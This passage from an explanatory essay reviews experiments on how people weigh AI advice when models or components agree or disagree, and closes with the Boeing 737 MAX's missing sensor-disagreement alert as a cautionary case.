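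Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, had 178 people try to identify fake hotel reviews. One group saw a model's label and the words that supported it. Another group also saw a second model's opposite label and its supporting words, and followed the first model's wrong labels less often. Showing evidence for and against a label from a single model was less effective, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing more information.

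Accuracy didn't change significantly. Reingold and colleagues argue that it would have fallen if people had also rejected more correct labels, but their test could easily have missed such a drop. The model was right about only 12 of the 20 reviews, so if people agreed with it 10 percentage points less often on all reviews, their accuracy would fall by 2 points, which is too little to detect reliably with about 45 people in each group. People who saw both explanations also agreed with the model about as often as people who had no AI help, which suggests that many of them ignored the advice.

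In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. All the participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts, which could disagree.

Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The extra trust came from cars for which the two verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them did not change people's decisions.

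Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement gave no information about accuracy. Trusting agreement was still a reasonable habit, because it does give some information in most real systems. But participants also rejected too much good advice. They were right 62% to 67% of the time, depending on what they saw, and could have reached 75% by always following the combined verdict.

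People also give up correct answers when several AI advisers are unanimous. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five models, each right 70% of the time. The tasks were to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone would want a second date. People were more accurate with three models than with one in the income and dating tasks, but they weren't significantly more accurate with five than with one in any task. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the majority of a three-model panel.

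| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right (%) | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90 | 21 |
| Income | Split | 46 | 60 |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54 | 42 |
| Reoffending | Split | 31 | 75 |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59 | 32 |
| Dating | Split | 37 | 65 |

Seeing a split panel made people more likely to keep their own answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy still improved after they saw a 2–1 or 4–1 split, but not after a 3–2 split. A clear majority with one dissenter therefore seems more useful than a nearly even split, at least for people who can't investigate further.

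Letting people choose when to see a second opinion may work better. Lu and colleagues tried this in a third experiment with 336 people. The 31 who asked at least once for opinions that usually agreed with the model followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who had no such option. They didn't reject correct advice significantly more often. This result is tentative because the group was small and self-selected.

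Mishra and colleagues propose showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability. For components A and B, the system could tell people that the displayed label is right 58% of the time when the two disagree. Their experiment didn't test this proposal. All four studies had online participants make quick choices between two options, so they provide little evidence about engineers who have time to examine a log.

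### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, though engineered rather than learned, shows what can happen when a system acts on one component and doesn't report a conflict. The airliner has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and their readings can conflict. A control function called MCAS used only one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated too steep an angle. False readings from one sensor triggered MCAS before the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

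Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which would appear when the two sensors gave clearly different readings. But the software turned the alert on only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, so it didn't work on about 80% of the aircraft. Boeing discovered the fault in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later update.

A working alert might not have saved either flight, because it gave no information about MCAS and the pilots already had several other warnings to deal with. Indonesia's accident investigators still listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash, partly because without it, the crew of the aircraft's previous flight couldn't report a sensor disagreement to the mechanics. That flight, the day before, had the same sensor fault but landed safely. If the crew had been able to report the disagreement, the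 mechanics might have found the faulty sensor before the next flight.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also made the alert work on every aircraft. MCAS stays off when the sensors disagree because two readings alone can't show which sensor is wrong. This is reasonable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.
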